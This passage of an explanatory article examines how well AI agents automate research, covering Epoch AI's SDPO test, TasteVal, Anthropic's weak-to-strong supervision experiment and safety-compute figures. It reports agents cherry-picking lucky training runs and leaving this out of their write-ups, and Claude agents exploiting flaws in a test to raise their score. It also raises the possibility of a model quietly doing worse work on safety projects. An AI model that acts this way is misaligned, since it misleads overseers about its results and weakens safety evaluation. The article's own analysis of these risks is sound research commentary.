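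Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain over the existing methods. If SDPO raised a score by 20 points, Sol's technique would have raised it by three. A more generous assessment gives Sol 35 percent, but its technique made training much slower, and the lower figure allows for this. Even the small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Owen's full report (2026), which has the same title, puts Fable 5 at 2 percent, effectively no improvement.

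Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Someone who trusted the write-ups would have believed that both projects had succeeded.

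Some newer models had probably been trained on text about SDPO, so Epoch AI couldn't use them to test whether they could invent it. They still didn't match the original result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial version of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

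AI agents wrote all the new code in these projects. By that measure the AI research was fully automated, but the agents produced almost nothing of value.

### Why both results can be right

TasteVal rewarded models for choosing and combining known techniques, while Epoch AI asked for a new technique. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final solutions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts hadn't invented anything either, so a model could beat them by making good choices. Of the experts' solutions, 20 percent followed an existing recipe, 72 percent combined existing components, and 8 percent modified an existing component.

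The human standard in Epoch AI's test was also much higher, because SDPO is a published method and most failed ideas never become papers. An ordinary researcher with the same 3,000 hours of chip time might well have failed to match it too. The results show that Fable 5 couldn't reproduce one of the field's successes, not that it is worse at research than a typical person in the field.

The models also differed. Opus 5.5 came out after the two models that Epoch AI asked to invent a technique, and it might have done better than they did. The separate coding agent in TasteVal probably matters less, because Opus 4.8's multiplier was almost the same when Jaffe and Sherburn had it do the whole job itself (0.80) as when it instructed the coding agent (0.84).

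In both tests, the models handled chance poorly. In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Epoch AI's agents did repeat experiments, but they did so to benefit from lucky results.

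How much these findings matter for the pace of AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from new ideas. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, are years apart. It says that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If so, TasteVal is closer to the work that produces most progress. But SDPO is a much smaller advance than the Transformer. It is a useful improvement to one stage of training, and if AI can't yet find improvements of that size, people still have to supply a good deal of the ordinary progress. METR's interviews at Anthropic that autumn suggest the same.

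### Alignment research with a clear score

Alignment researchers use the same coding agents as their colleagues, so they might hope for the same benefits. The most encouraging evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 on how a supervisor can train a system more capable than itself, a problem that may become urgent if AI surpasses people.

Researchers study this with two AI models. A weak model plays the human supervisor and labels examples, and a stronger model learns from those labels, mistakes included. The aim is to find a way of training the strong model so that it does better than its teacher. Researchers measure success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

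PGR = (strong model's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

For example, suppose the weak teacher scores 60 percent and the strong model would score 80 percent if trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70 percent has a PGR of 0.5, because it recovers half of the 20-point gap.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97, according to Anthropic. In the example above, the researchers would have brought the strong model to about 65 percent and the agents to more than 79 percent. The Decoder reports that nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, shared their findings on a forum. Each agent began with a deliberately vague suggestion about where to look but designed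 its own experiments.

The agents worked on it for 800 hours in total, far longer than the people did. Two people working eight hours a day for a seven-day week would put in 112. But the whole effort cost only about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including training the models. At that price, a company doesn't need its agents to be as efficient as people.

The result has serious limits, however. People chose the problem and decided how to score it, so the agents only had to raise a single number. They sometimes did this by exploiting flaws in the test, including some that Anthropic's researchers hadn't anticipated, according to the technical account on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. Both models in the experiment were small, and the method didn't transfer cleanly when Anthropic tried it on models of the size it sells. The agents may have found a method that suited those two models and that set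 of questions, rather than a general way for a weak supervisor to train a stronger system.

In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public tests of deception, flattery and other common failures. The best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, so the poor transfer in the first study looks less like a general rule. But Claude again had a score to improve, and a model can do well on a test for deception without being honest in situations the test doesn't cover.

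### When there is no agreed score

Much of alignment research has no such number, and experts often disagree about which projects are worth doing. Anthropic built a test called TASTE (unrelated to TasteVal) to see whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with the official answers about 77 percent of the time.

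The researchers reached even that much agreement only after discussing their scores and discarding those they were unsure of. Before that, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50. Fable 5, the best model Anthropic tested, matched the official answers 60 percent of the time when it reasoned at length. With only 92 pairs, that is barely distinguishable from guessing.

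The experts started out agreeing with one another so little that it would be unfair to conclude that Fable 5 has bad taste in safety research. But low agreement also makes training difficult. A company can train a model to write better code because tests show whether the code works, but it is much harder to train a model to choose better safety projects if the people marking its answers can't agree on what a good choice is.

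The technical account of the supervision experiment says the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing good evaluations. Agents can pursue almost any score researchers give them. The researchers' main job therefore becomes finding scores that can't rise unless the model gets safer, which nobody has a general way to do.

### The same share of code, different gains

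Two teams could have the same share of AI-written code but benefit very differently. One might be trying to make a model better at mathematics, and the other to find out whether a model deceives its users. The mathematics team can check answers automatically and spends most of its time on code. The other team spends most of its time designing situations in which a deceptive model might reveal its deception, then reading what the model did. If AI wrote all the code for both teams and made coding ten times faster, the mathematics team would save a larger share of its time.

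| | Mathematics project | Deception project |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code before AI | 10 days | 4 days |
| Designing tests and judging results | 2 days | 8 days |
| Total before AI | 12 days | 12 days |
| Total with AI | 3 days | 8.4 days |
| Speed-up | 4 times | 1.4 times |

These numbers are invented, and AI can also help design tests and read transcripts, but handing over that work is risky for the deception team. If the team uses a similar model to judge whether the first one is deceptive, the second model may be deceptive too, or may simply overstate the result as Epoch AI's agents did. A bad judge is less of a risk for the mathematics team, because a training method that doesn't work will eventually produce a model that gets its sums wrong, while a failed safety method may go unnoticed until the model does something harmful.

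Safety research and work on making models more capable both include some tasks with a clear score and others that rely on researchers' judgement. Anthropic's agents showed that some safety work can be clearly scored, and AI may speed up that work as much as any other research. Safety probably has more of the work that is hard to score, but no one has published a measurement of how much AI speeds up each kind of research, so the size of the difference is unknown.

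Safety research also uses a small share of Anthropic's compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the company put safety work at about 6 percent of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July. AI-driven research took about 12 percent in the same week, but the figures don't show how much of that research was about safety.

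The 6 percent figure should be treated cautiously. It covers a single week, when one large training run could have made safety's share unusually small. It depends on what Anthropic counts as safety, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. It measures computing power rather than people, and a researcher who reads transcripts all day uses very little computing power. No outsider has confirmed the figure, because Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how the company divides its compute. Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if AI companies agree to slow down.

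If the estimate is roughly right, other work gets almost 16 times as much computing power as safety research. AI could double what Anthropic learns from each hour of computing without changing that ratio. If AI helped safety research less than other work, safety would fall further behind, as Carlsmith feared when he described the two feedback loops in 2025.

A model could also, in principle, do worse work on safety projects than on others without disclosing it. If it wrote all the code for both, a count of AI-written lines would not show the difference in quality.
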